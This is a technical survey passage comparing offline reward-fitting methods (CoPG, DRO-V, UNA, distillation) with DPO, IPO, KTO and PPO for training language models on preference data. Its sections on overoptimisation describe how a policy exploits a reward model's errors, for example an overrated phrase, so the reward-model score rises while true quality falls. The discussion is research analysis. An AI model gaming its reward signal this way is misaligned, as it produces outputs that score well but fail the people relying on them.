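The theorems on reward fitting assume unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit every score. Real training has neither, so experiments are needed to show how well the methods work on stored responses. PPO ordinarily cannot run on a fixed dataset. Flet-Berliac and colleagues note that it could attempt at most one round of improvement, and only with a value network and the probability that the source assigned to each stored response. The experiments therefore compare reward fitting with DPO, IPO and KTO, and outperforming these methods is not direct evidence of an advantage over PPO.

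### Scores against rankings on the same pairs

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested CoPG on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human-written summaries to get the reference policy, then trained a reward model on pairs of summaries that annotators had compared. The reward model agreed with the annotators on 89.1% of the training pairs but only 72.8% of the validation pairs. The researchers still treated its scores as the truth because they wanted to know whether CoPG could maximise a given reward, not whether the summaries got better.

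DPO and IPO trained on the same pairs as CoPG, with the higher-scoring summary in each pair relabelled as the winner. All three methods therefore optimized for the same reward, but only CoPG used the size of the score gap.

Each method made two passes over the pairs. Every 50 steps, the policy summarised 128 validation posts and the reward model scored the summaries. CoPG worked well for β between 0.03 and 0.1, and best at 0.06. With a larger β, the reward rose less because the penalty kept the policy near the reference. With too small a β, the reward fell during training, although the loss on validation pairs showed no sign of overfitting. That loss measures the fit on stored responses, which may be quite different from the ones the policy is writing. Offline training therefore still requires generating and scoring some responses to detect a collapse. DPO also became unstable at low β, but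 IPO remained stable even at 0.003, the lowest value tried.

In the final comparison, Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested each method with its best β on 1,024 validation posts. CoPG reached the highest reward and did so fastest, while IPO came second and DPO last. But they used the same reward model for training, choosing β and final scoring. The result therefore shows that CoPG maximises a given reward better than methods trained only on rankings, but not that people would prefer its summaries. Overoptimisation could account for part of its lead. The comparison also covers only one dataset, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across random seeds.

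DPO came last, although in theory it should reach the same optimum as CoPG. Flet-Berliac and colleagues suggest that it would need several labels for the same pair to do so. Repeated labels would not help here, because the reward model would rank the pair the same way every time and the gap between the pair's implied rewards would keep growing.

### DPO's implied rewards have no upper limit

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse this growth in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They consider a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair and each pair has one label, which is close to how preference data usually look. DPO's loss on a pair, −log σ(h), keeps falling as the implied gap h grows, so no finite gap minimises it. If the policy can set the probability of each response separately, the loss approaches its minimum only as the probability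 of every losing response goes to zero. This is true for any β, though β affects how quickly training approaches that point.

The DPO loss can also be low when the winning responses are unlikely. The earlier three-response example shows this when the reference is uniform, β = 0.5, and the data contain only one pair, in which response 1 beat response 3. The policy (0.001, 0.999, 10⁻²⁰) has an implied gap of 19.6 and a DPO loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The correct policy, (0.705, 0.260, 0.035), has a gap of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. DPO's loss therefore favours the first policy, even though it almost never produces the winner and nearly always produces response 2, which is not in the data.

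Reward fitting has a finite target of 1.5 for this pair, so the first policy's residual is −18.1 and the update strongly raises the probability of response 3 relative to response 1. But the target constrains only the ratio between these two responses, so the policy can still put nearly all its probability on response 2, which the data don't cover. Fisch and colleagues prove that the reward-fitting optimum is well behaved when the winner's probability is fixed, so their proof doesn't cover this case.

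They also use a toy model to show how the winner can lose probability when it shares most of its words with the loser. The model draws each word independently from the same distribution. Suppose it has a four-word vocabulary, the winner is "the cat sat" and the loser is "the cat ran". Each DPO step raises the logit of "sat" and lowers that of "ran" by the same amount. The winner's probability rises from 0.016 to 0.022, then falls to 0.002 by the time each logit has moved by 3. At that point, "sat sat sat" has a probability of 0.75.

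Reward fitting moves the logits along the same path but stops when the log-ratio between winner and loser reaches Δr/β. A target of 1.4 would stop it near the peak. A target of 6 (a score gap of 1.5 at β = 0.25) would take it to "sat sat sat". So whether reward fitting prevents this kind of collapse depends on the size of the scores, the size of β, and the other pairs in the data.

Fisch and colleagues show that, because IPO's target is fixed, extra evidence for a ranking can weaken the learned preference when it should strengthen it. If the labels rank response 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, IPO separates 1 and 3 by twice its target. Adding the label that 1 beats 3 reduces their separation to 4/3 of the target.

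*Explicit Preference Optimization* raises a different objection to both DPO and IPO. It proves, under mild assumptions, that if either method improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. An ideal policy here gives each answer in proportion to people's preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the reference already writes A 70% of the time. With β = 1 and many sampled labels, DPO raises this to 84%. Reward fitting on the matching Bradley–Terry scores gives the same 84%, because the KL-penalised objective itself multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β). This is worse if the model should mirror the spread of opinion, but not if it should give the more popular answer more often.

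### Matching reward models when the preferences are biased

As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues train a reward model on the preference data, then use the paired squared loss to fit the policy to the model's scores on the same stored pairs. They call this reward-model distillation. The scores can be computed once, in parallel, before policy training, which is much faster than generating new text.

A reward model's scores are finite, so the policy's targets are too. But the reward model trains on the same labels with the same logistic loss, which also keeps falling as the gap between the scores in each pair widens. Its scores stay moderate only if training stops early enough, regularisation limits them, or the model generalises across pairs. The practical advantage of a separate network is that a developer can choose its size and stopping point without changing the policy's.

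A single reward model may also be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues extend the method to a family of them. Their pessimistic objective is to find the policy with the best worst-case improvement over the reference across the family. In practice, they add a penalty to the squared loss against whichever reward model the policy currently fits best, chosen separately for each batch. The penalty is γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which averages log(π_ref/π_θ) over the reference's responses. This KL divergence is in the opposite direction to the usual one, and it becomes large when the policy gives little probability to responses that are likely under the reference. It therefore discourages the policy from shifting probability from ordinary responses to unseen ones.

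Fisch and colleagues derive this loss from a theorem that, among the optimal policies for the members of the family, the pessimistic optimum is the one closest to the reference in this reversed divergence. The theorem holds if the family also contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail for a short list of models. Suppose there are two responses, one model scores them (1, 0), the other scores them (0, 1), and the reference is uniform. Any move away from the reference lowers the expected reward under one of the models, so the pessimistic policy is the reference itself. The theorem would instead give the optimal policy for one of the two models. With a handful of reward models, the practical loss is therefore better understood as choosing one of them than as protecting against the worst one.

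To test the method, Fisch and colleagues built a bias into the Reddit summarisation data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the human comparisons and relabelled every pair with it, so that they could later use it to measure true quality. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. A learner that comes to favour shorter summaries from the 20% set will score badly, because the oracle more often prefers the longer one.

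Researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with DPO, IPO and several versions of distillation. For the main ensemble version of distillation, they drew five subsets from each training set and trained one reward model on each subset. The longer summary was preferred in 20% of comparisons in one subset, and in 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% in the others.

When the longer summary won at most half the time, every version of distillation beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble was generally the best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best, again significantly outperforming DPO and IPO. DPO with the reversed KL penalty but no reward model did no better than the distillation methods, so most of the improvement seems to come from fitting reward scores instead of preference labels.

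The ensemble's success depended on knowing the bias in advance. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy tended to match the reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones. Fisch and colleagues could build those subsets because they knew length was the problem. They also tried an ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training, which requires no such knowledge, but it gave no gain.

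Without an artificial bias, distillation's advantage over DPO nearly disappears. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, single-model distillation in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost the same share. These experiments support using distillation to protect against misleading labels, but give little reason to expect better results on ordinary data.

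### Single responses with ratings

KTO is the natural alternative to DRO-V when the data have no pairs or a developer wants to use each response separately, since it needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. Richemond and colleagues compared the two on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts, responses and quality ratings. They rescaled the ratings to mean 0 and variance 1 and used them directly as rewards.

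The policies were two instruction-tuned T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged which of two responses was more helpful. The table gives win rates over 5,000 test prompts.

| Policy | DRO-V against starting model | KTO against starting model | DRO-V against KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Large, 770 million | 78.9% | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| T5 XL, 3 billion | 81.5% | 78.2% | 57.5% |

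The standard deviations for the direct comparisons were 1.0 and 0.8 points, calculated across five groups of test prompts, not across training runs.

DRO-V beat KTO at both model sizes, but by much less with the larger model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the lead may partly reflect how Richemond and colleagues set up KTO. They labelled a response desirable if its rating was above the average for its batch, which mixed different prompts, so even the worst response to an easy prompt might count as desirable. DRO-V, by contrast, received the full ratings and could learn a separate value for each prompt.

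They also tuned KTO's penalty strength over only three values, 0.1, 1 and 5, and only on the smaller model. KTO's win rates against the starting model were 63.5%, 61.9% and 67.5%, so the best value was at the edge of the range and a stronger penalty might have done better. DRO-V scored 70.5%, 78.9% and 76.6% at the same values. Even its worst setting beat KTO's best, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference on the smaller model.

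The other variations tested how much the value network matters. After 10,000 steps, DRO-V with two separate networks beat the starting model 76.6% of the time. This win rate fell to 72.1% with a single value for each whole batch, which ignores differences between prompts, and to between 55.5% and 57.6% when the value came from the policy network.

DRO-V was not very sensitive to the learning rate. The win rate stayed between 78.4% and 78.9% when the learning rate for both networks varied from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, though it fell to 73.7% at 10⁻⁵. This is evidence that DRO-V is stable across hyperparameter settings, but only for one dataset and one model size.

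The data were also easier to learn from than the logs that motivate the method. UltraFeedback can have several rated responses to the same prompt, so the value network may have been able to estimate a prompt's typical rating from that prompt's own ratings instead of from similar prompts. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models.

### Human ratings and newer models

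The experiments above used models from 2023 or earlier. The revised version of *UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested reward fitting on newer models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, both released in 2025. UNA, short for unified alignment, is the method that leaves out the soft value. The updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) cites the revised paper as a 2026 work.

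The scores came from the HelpSteer2 dataset, in which human annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Wang and colleagues combined helpfulness, correctness and coherence into one score, with weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45, and normalised it. DPO trained on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, while KTO and a binary version of UNA treated them as separate good and bad examples.

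The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions.

| Model | Before training | DPO | KTO | UNA, binary labels | UNA, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.6 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.7 | 40.4 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 64.4 |

On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, UNA with scores beat the better of DPO and KTO by 10 to 12 points on three models and by 1.5 points on Gemma. However, on a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored below both methods on Llama and Gemma. Another version of UNA scored higher on many tests, but it also trained on binary labels from a different dataset, as Wang and colleagues note, so its results are not comparable.

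The large gains from UNA with scores may come from its learning rate rather than its loss. It used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, six times that of every other method. The binary version, which used the lower rate, finished within about a point of KTO on TruthfulQA for all four models. Wang and colleagues searched for the best combination of β and learning rate, so the difference in rates could be a result of tuning. But DPO changed Gemma's and Qwen's TruthfulQA scores by no more than a point, which suggests that it had barely trained them.

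A second possible explanation is imitation. All four models were base models, which usually improve a great deal when they learn to copy assistant-style answers. UNA encourages such copying because it subtracts no soft value. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the loss compares them directly with the implied reward, the early updates raise the probability of nearly every response in the dataset. DPO's loss does not have this effect because it depends only on the difference between two responses' implied rewards. The obvious control would have been supervised training on the HelpSteer2 responses, but Wang and colleagues report no such run.

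*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) names another weakness of UNA, that the implied reward explodes when the reference gives a good response almost no probability. This is less serious than it sounds, because training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the implied reward of even a very unlikely response is zero. If the policy later makes that response too probable, the residual becomes negative and the update lowers its probability. The survey's other objection is that a supervised loss of this kind makes it difficult to produce new and better lines of reasoning. This is the coverage problem again, which affects every method that trains on a fixed dataset.

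Wang and colleagues also ran an online version of UNA, which is outside the fixed-dataset setting but allows a comparison with PPO. Both methods generated responses to HelpSteer2 prompts and used the same reward model. UNA took 6.5 hours for 20,000 steps on eight A100 processors, compared with about 8 hours for PPO. On IFEval, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 38.5 before further training, 38.5 after PPO and 39.2 after UNA. Qwen2 1.5B Instruct scored 22.2 before further training, 22.4 after PPO and 24.8 after UNA. PPO hardly changed either model's score, so the comparison is better evidence about training time than about quality.

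### Simulated control

Robotics researchers have applied implied rewards to simulated control, where a policy chooses a sequence of movements and people compare stretches of behaviour. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) trains a network Q(s,a) to predict the total future reward after action a in state s. The implied reward of the action is Q(s,a) minus the discounted value of the next state. Training fits these rewards to the recorded comparisons, so the method needs no separate reward network. On robotics benchmarks it was competitive with baselines that had two to ten times as many parameters. One of these, Preference Transformer, has 2.9 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about savings in models with billions. The implied reward also changes whenever the policy does, which sometimes made learning less stable than with a fixed reward. Reward fitting on a language model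 avoids this problem when the scores come from a reward model that has finished training.

Contrastive Preference Learning removes the value network as well. It scores a segment of behaviour by the discounted sum of the policy's log-probabilities for its actions, and puts the difference between two segments' scores into a logistic loss, much as DPO does for two responses. PEBBLE instead trains an explicit reward model on human comparisons and a critic on a replay buffer of the agent's past behaviour, and it rescores the whole buffer each time the reward model changes. The critic estimates the value of individual actions, so PEBBLE can reuse old behaviour without importance ratios. PEBBLE is off-policy but not offline, because the agent keeps adding new behaviour to the buffer.

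## Experiments that change the source of the data

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared offline DPO with online PPO and argued that offline training has extra local minima. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, notes that this comparison changes the loss as well as the data. The comparison therefore can't show which change matters. A cleaner experiment keeps the loss fixed and changes only where the responses come from.

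### The same loss on stored and fresh responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study that predates AGRO, used IPO's loss for both offline and online runs. In the offline runs, T5 models trained on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. In the online runs, the current policy generated both responses and a preference model chose the preferred one. This preference model was trained on the same dataset, so the online runs used no extra human judgements. A separate "golden" preference model stood in for people and compared the trained policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline.

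The researchers compared runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model. On all four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat comparisons), the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Online training reached a higher peak on all four, by a wider margin on summarisation and helpfulness, and generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The offline results pooled many hyperparameter settings while the online runs used a single fixed setting, so more tuning can't explain the online advantage. But matching on KL divergence does not account for the work of generating and ranking the fresh responses used in online training.

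Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Neither wider data coverage nor higher-quality responses convincingly explained it alone. The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss closer to supervised imitation. Offline training did improve when the responses came from a distribution close to the starting policy, much as they do in the first stage of an online run.

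They also tested whether offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad. Any policy can rank a pair of responses by comparing their implied rewards. The offline policies ranked pairs more accurately than the online ones but wrote worse responses. The policy (0.001, 0.999, 10⁻²⁰) from the last section shows how this can happen. It ranks its training pair correctly but almost never writes the winner.

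These results show that fresh samples help when the loss stays the same. The study did not include PPO, and its models were not state of the art even in 2024, so the results don't establish how much PPO's loss adds.

### A gap that theory does not predict

The online advantage is puzzling because a reward model contains no human judgements beyond those in its training data. Two-stage training finds the reward function that best explains the comparisons and then the best policy for it, while DPO searches for that policy directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that both methods reach the same policy in the ideal case where the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and every step is exact. The result holds even if the data cover the possible responses poorly.

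The anonymous researchers checked this by training Pythia models, a family of open models, to summarize Reddit posts. Every run used DPO's loss. The offline runs used about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online runs, the researchers trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones on 600 prompts. The table gives win rates averaged over three seeds. For the last column, the starting model wrote the offline pairs and GPT-4o labelled them.

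| Training | 1.4B, human labels | 2.8B, human labels | 1.4B, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% | 65.2% |

With human labels, online DPO beat one pass of offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, after the same number of gradient steps. With 600 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so this difference is probably real. In the last column, where the offline pairs also came from the starting model, the difference shrinks to 2 points. Most of the first-round gap may therefore come from whose responses the model trains on, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding about nearby data. However, the comparison is confounded because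 GPT-4o was both labeller and judge in that column, and the online pairs were selected from 25 samples.

The training was "online" only in a weak sense, because the researchers generated all the responses before a round began and did not refresh them during it. The gain did not require a fresh sample at every step, since one pass takes about 730 gradient steps and by the end the policy was training on responses from a model hundreds of updates old.

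### Eliminating other explanations

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers five rival explanations for the gap. The first is that the policy's own samples have some intrinsic value. The researchers reject it because sampling creates no new information about human preferences. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a computational benefit, since a reward model's scores on new text may make existing information easier to use in training.

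They therefore tested a computational version, related to Xu and colleagues' claim that offline optimisation is harder. Adding prompts from another dataset nearly tripled the online training data but raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% at 1.4 billion parameters, and from 60.8% to 61.2% at 2.8 billion. More redundant data made little difference at that point, but the first set of new responses could have made optimisation easier, with quickly diminishing returns.

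In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song and colleagues (2024) attributed the gap between offline and online training to the KL penalty, which can be enforced properly with offline data only if the data covers the responses of every possible policy. Their remedy keeps the offline preference pairs but measures the KL divergence on fresh responses, which need no labels. According to the submission, this penalty doesn't fully close the gap. The submission also cites SimPO, which performs well without a reference policy, and tasks where online training does better even though staying close to the reference hardly matters.

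Its final objection, that its online and offline runs used the same penalty, is weaker. Song and colleagues argue that the same penalty works less well on offline data, so they would predict a gap between these runs.

Another possibility is that varied training data helps separate reward models more than it helps policies. If so, the advantage of online training should shrink when all the comparisons come from one model. In the last column of the table, which tests this, online DPO still added 8.4 points to the offline DPO policy, although the combined run had twice as many gradient steps. With human labels, the equivalent run beat two passes of offline DPO by 7.1 points with the same number of steps.

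The researchers could not rule out the fifth explanation, that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. At 1.4 billion parameters, the separate reward model had a likelihood of 0.593 on held-out comparisons, compared with 0.567 for a policy trained as a reward model without a reference and 0.526 for DPO's implied reward. The models ranked in the same order when each picked the best of up to 25 new responses. The researchers argue that this explanation leaves open why the separate model would generalise better, since all three models started from the same network and learned from the same comparisons.

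### Rewards may be easier to learn than policies

The submission's explanation is that judging a complete response is often simpler than writing one. Suppose a good summary must mention a dog's name and its illness within 50 tokens. A reward model can check for both facts once the summary is finished, but at every token the policy has to account for how likely each continuation is to fit them into the remaining space. In the token-level derivation, this means the policy's probabilities must encode the soft value of each partial response.

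The argument that rewards need less data than policies relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions from fewer examples. It doesn't depend on the reward model being smaller, since the two models are often the same size. If the true reward is simple, the first stage finds a simple reward function, and the second searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Offline DPO uses the same number of comparisons to search among all policies. A further theorem shows that DPO-style fitting would match two-stage training if it were restricted to the smaller set, but nobody knows a direct way to impose that restriction.

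Some evidence supports the premise. At selecting the best of several summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a much smaller reward model did nearly as well as one as large as the policy. A larger policy improved the results, but a reward model larger than the policy brought no discernible gain.

The researchers then tried to eliminate the gap between online and offline DPO. They first reduced the task to two-word summaries, which require little planning. Online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate by 1.3 points, from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with 9.6 points on full summaries. They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a hidden human-written summary. This made the reward as complicated as the task, because predicting it requires knowing the hidden text. Online DPO scored 0.352, offline DPO scored 0.354, and a second offline pass reached 0.358.

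Both results are consistent with the explanation, but also with others. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a dataset covers a larger share of them, and Song and colleagues' account also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the text that determined the score, so any account in which online training needs an accurate reward model predicts no gain. The offline pairs in that test were also already the best and worst of 25 samples from the starting model. The submission claims only that it found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

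If the explanation is right, the statistical benefit comes from learning a reward model, so reward-fitting methods that reuse old responses lose less than "online beats offline" suggests. The submission lists off-policy algorithms that use learned reward models as a direction for future work. But a reward model constrains the policy only on the responses it scores. When Fisch and colleagues scored the original preference pairs without generating new responses, training with a single reward model beat DPO by only 1.4 points against the starting model. The Pythia runs gained about 6 points with new responses from the starting model. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it favours stored responses from the starting model over those from people or other models.

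The Pythia runs also used the reward model only to rank responses, so they don't test whether fitting the size of the score gap would help further.

### Does equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace the difference between DPO and two-stage training to the reference policy. They write δ for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The KL-penalised optimum satisfies

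δ\* = δ_ref + Δr/β

Like IPO's margin, the correction Δr/β can be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking, in which case δ\* stays negative. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if δ\* is positive for every pair in the data.

The proof doesn't establish this, because its two halves make different assumptions about the labels. The first half assumes they are sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, in which case DPO's optimum is δ\* whatever its sign. The second half assumes each pair has one fixed winner, so DPO overshoots δ\* even when the reference already ranks the pair correctly.

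The equivalence therefore depends on the labels, not on the sign of δ\*. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues clarify that the implied reward can validly be substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula for either sign, and that their condition concerns only whether the objectives are equivalent.

Their measurements are still informative about the reference policy. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, δ\* was negative or zero for 45.5% of the pairs in a standard preference dataset. The average correction Δr/β was 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the percentage mostly reflects how often the reference gives the preferred response a lower probability. A response that is 100 tokens longer can easily have a log-probability 50 lower, however good it is, so the percentage doesn't measure how often the reference prefers bad answers.

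An average Δr/β of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means an average score gap of 0.02. Fitting this gap directly would change the relative probability of an average pair by a factor of only 1.22. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap this small would mean that people choose the winner just 50.5% of the time, so the scores are probably not on that model's scale. This doesn't affect a ranking loss, but a reward-fitting loss would need rescaled scores or a much smaller β.

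Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a margin to DPO's loss to push δ above zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The gap was much larger when they first damaged the reference policy by training it on rejected responses from 20% of the data: CPO then had a length-controlled win rate of 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO 17.2%. A bad reference policy clearly harms DPO, and reward fitting with a fixed reference has no built-in protection against this either, because it aims for the same δ\*. The main comparison includes no run with a reward model and PPO, so it doesn't test the claimed difference between DPO and RLHF.

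### A reward model trained on another policy's responses

Fresh responses also create a problem, because the reward model was trained on comparisons of an earlier model's responses, and the policy's responses gradually stop resembling them.

Suppose people like summaries more as they get longer, up to 50 words, and less after that. Most of the comparisons involve summaries of 20 to 40 words, and the reward model can only reward or penalise length. It learns that longer is better, and still rewards length when the policy writes 80 words. Giving more weight to the few comparisons of long summaries would correct this. A reward model flexible enough to fit preferences at all lengths would not need the weights if it had enough data.

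Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this correction without collecting new labels. They train with PPO for 100,000 samples and then weight each original comparison by

w = π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x) / (π_1(y_w|x) π_1(y_l|x))

where π is the current policy and π_1 the starting model that wrote the compared responses. They retrain the reward model with these weights and continue PPO, repeating the cycle for two or three stages. At each new stage they also make the current policy the reference for the KL penalty and reset the value network and the optimiser.

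Skywork 8B, a large reward model, labelled the training comparisons and judged the results in place of people. The table shows win rates against the reference summaries on the Reddit task.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% |
| PPO (GRPO at 6.9B) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% |
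| Corrected reward model, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% |

The corrected method was best in all four columns. Only the first column averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method. In another test, where GPT-4.1 Nano provided the labels and the judgements, the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with the corrected method.

DPO beat ordinary PPO by 17.5 points on Pythia 2.8B and GRPO by 5.4 points on Pythia 6.9B. These are single runs, and PPO scored lower at 2.8 billion parameters than at 1 billion, which suggests that something went wrong in training. The results still show that an online method can lose to an offline one in practice. The online advantage that Tang and colleagues found applies when the online run works well and uses the same loss as the offline run.

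Most of the improvement over PPO may come from moving the KL reference rather than from correcting the reward model. In a single-seed ablation on Pythia 1B, PPO scored 59.6%. Resetting the value network and optimiser gave 60.0%, and moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Moving the reference therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained in three stages. Weakening PPO's KL penalty also helped, but did not match the full method. REBEL also moves its reference every round, so anyone comparing it with fixed-reference PPO should check how much of the difference comes from the moving reference alone.

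The weights are also nearly uniform. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues raise each ratio to the power 0.001 in their language-model runs, so a comparison whose weight should be e^100 times another's gets only about 1.1 times as much. Their theorem shows that the reward model approaches the best fit for the current policy as the data grow, but it applies to the weights without this exponent. Its error bound is proportional to the largest weight, which is enormous for long text. The ablation with a moved reference doesn't retrain the reward model, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of retraining.

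The method needs the starting model's probability for every compared response, so it cannot use text written by people. Two related baselines do not need these probabilities. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) multiplies DPO's loss on each stored pair by a weight based on the current policy's probabilities. It scored 47.0% on Pythia 1B, 3.3 points above DPO, but showed no consistent advantage elsewhere. The other baseline retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses with synthetic labels. It scored 57.1% on Pythia 1B, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points across seeds.

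### Overoptimisation under reward fitting

An exact fit reproduces the reward model's errors along with its correct scores, and β determines how much those errors lower true quality. Suppose 99.9% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have both a score and a true quality of 2. The remaining 0.1% contain a phrase that the reward model overrates, so they score 5 but have a true quality of 0. The exact optimum then depends on β as follows.

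| β | Probability of the overrated response | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 2.06 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 2.86 | 1.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.994 | 4.98 | 0.01 |

As in REBEL, moving the reference has the same kind of effect as lowering β. With β = 1, the probability of the overrated response is 2% after one exact round, 29% after two and 89% after three. Ackermann and colleagues therefore update the reward model when they move the reference. In their ablation, the policy improved even with the old reward model, so on that task the original penalty was also preventing real improvement.

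A fixed dataset can delay this failure. If the dataset has eight responses per prompt from the reference policy, the overrated response appears among them for fewer than 1% of prompts, so training seldom includes its inflated score. In online training, every increase in the response's probability makes it more common in the next batch, where its inflated score raises its probability further. But the stored data don't keep that probability low either. If the overrated phrase resembles something in high-scoring stored responses, the network may generalise to it without ever having trained on it.

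Offline training doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the offline policies also got worse beyond a certain KL divergence, and their peak performance was lower than that of the online policies. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO and WPO did worse with longer training on the summarisation task, so they reported results for both after 100,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for PPO.

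Having few human comparisons, unlike having few stored responses, makes the reward model itself less accurate. When Ackermann and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons, their method still improved on PPO, but DPO and WPO outperformed the online methods on the smallest datasets. Fresh samples are less useful when the reward model scoring them is inaccurate. None of these experiments varies the amount of data under a reward-fitting loss, so how far the same trade-off applies to CoPG or DRO-V has not been measured.

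## Experiments against PPO with fresh samples

When a reward-fitting method and PPO both generate new responses as they train, comparing them tests the loss but not whether either method can learn from another policy's responses. In REBEL's main runs, for example, Gao and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the current policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that APA beat PPO on fresh samples, but its performance dropped significantly when they trained it on a fixed dataset.

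The comparisons also use two kinds of reward. REBEL, APA and some of the GIFT runs used learned reward models, which a policy can exploit. A\*-PO and the other GIFT runs used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so their results are weak evidence about overoptimisation.

### REBEL against PPO on summaries

Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model the same size as the policy. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones on 600 test posts. The table gives averages over three seeds. Iterative DPO, like REBEL, samples pairs from the current policy and updates its reference policy each round, but it uses only which response scored higher.

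| Size | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | Offline DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 |
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| 1.4B | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| 1.4B | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| 2.8B | Offline DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| 2.8B | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| 2.8B | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

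REBEL beat PPO by 3.4 points at 1.4 billion parameters and by 2.8 points at 2.8 billion. The standard deviations across seeds were 1.3 to 1.4 points, so without a real difference, a gap this large would appear about one time in twenty at each size. REBEL's lead is probably real but small.

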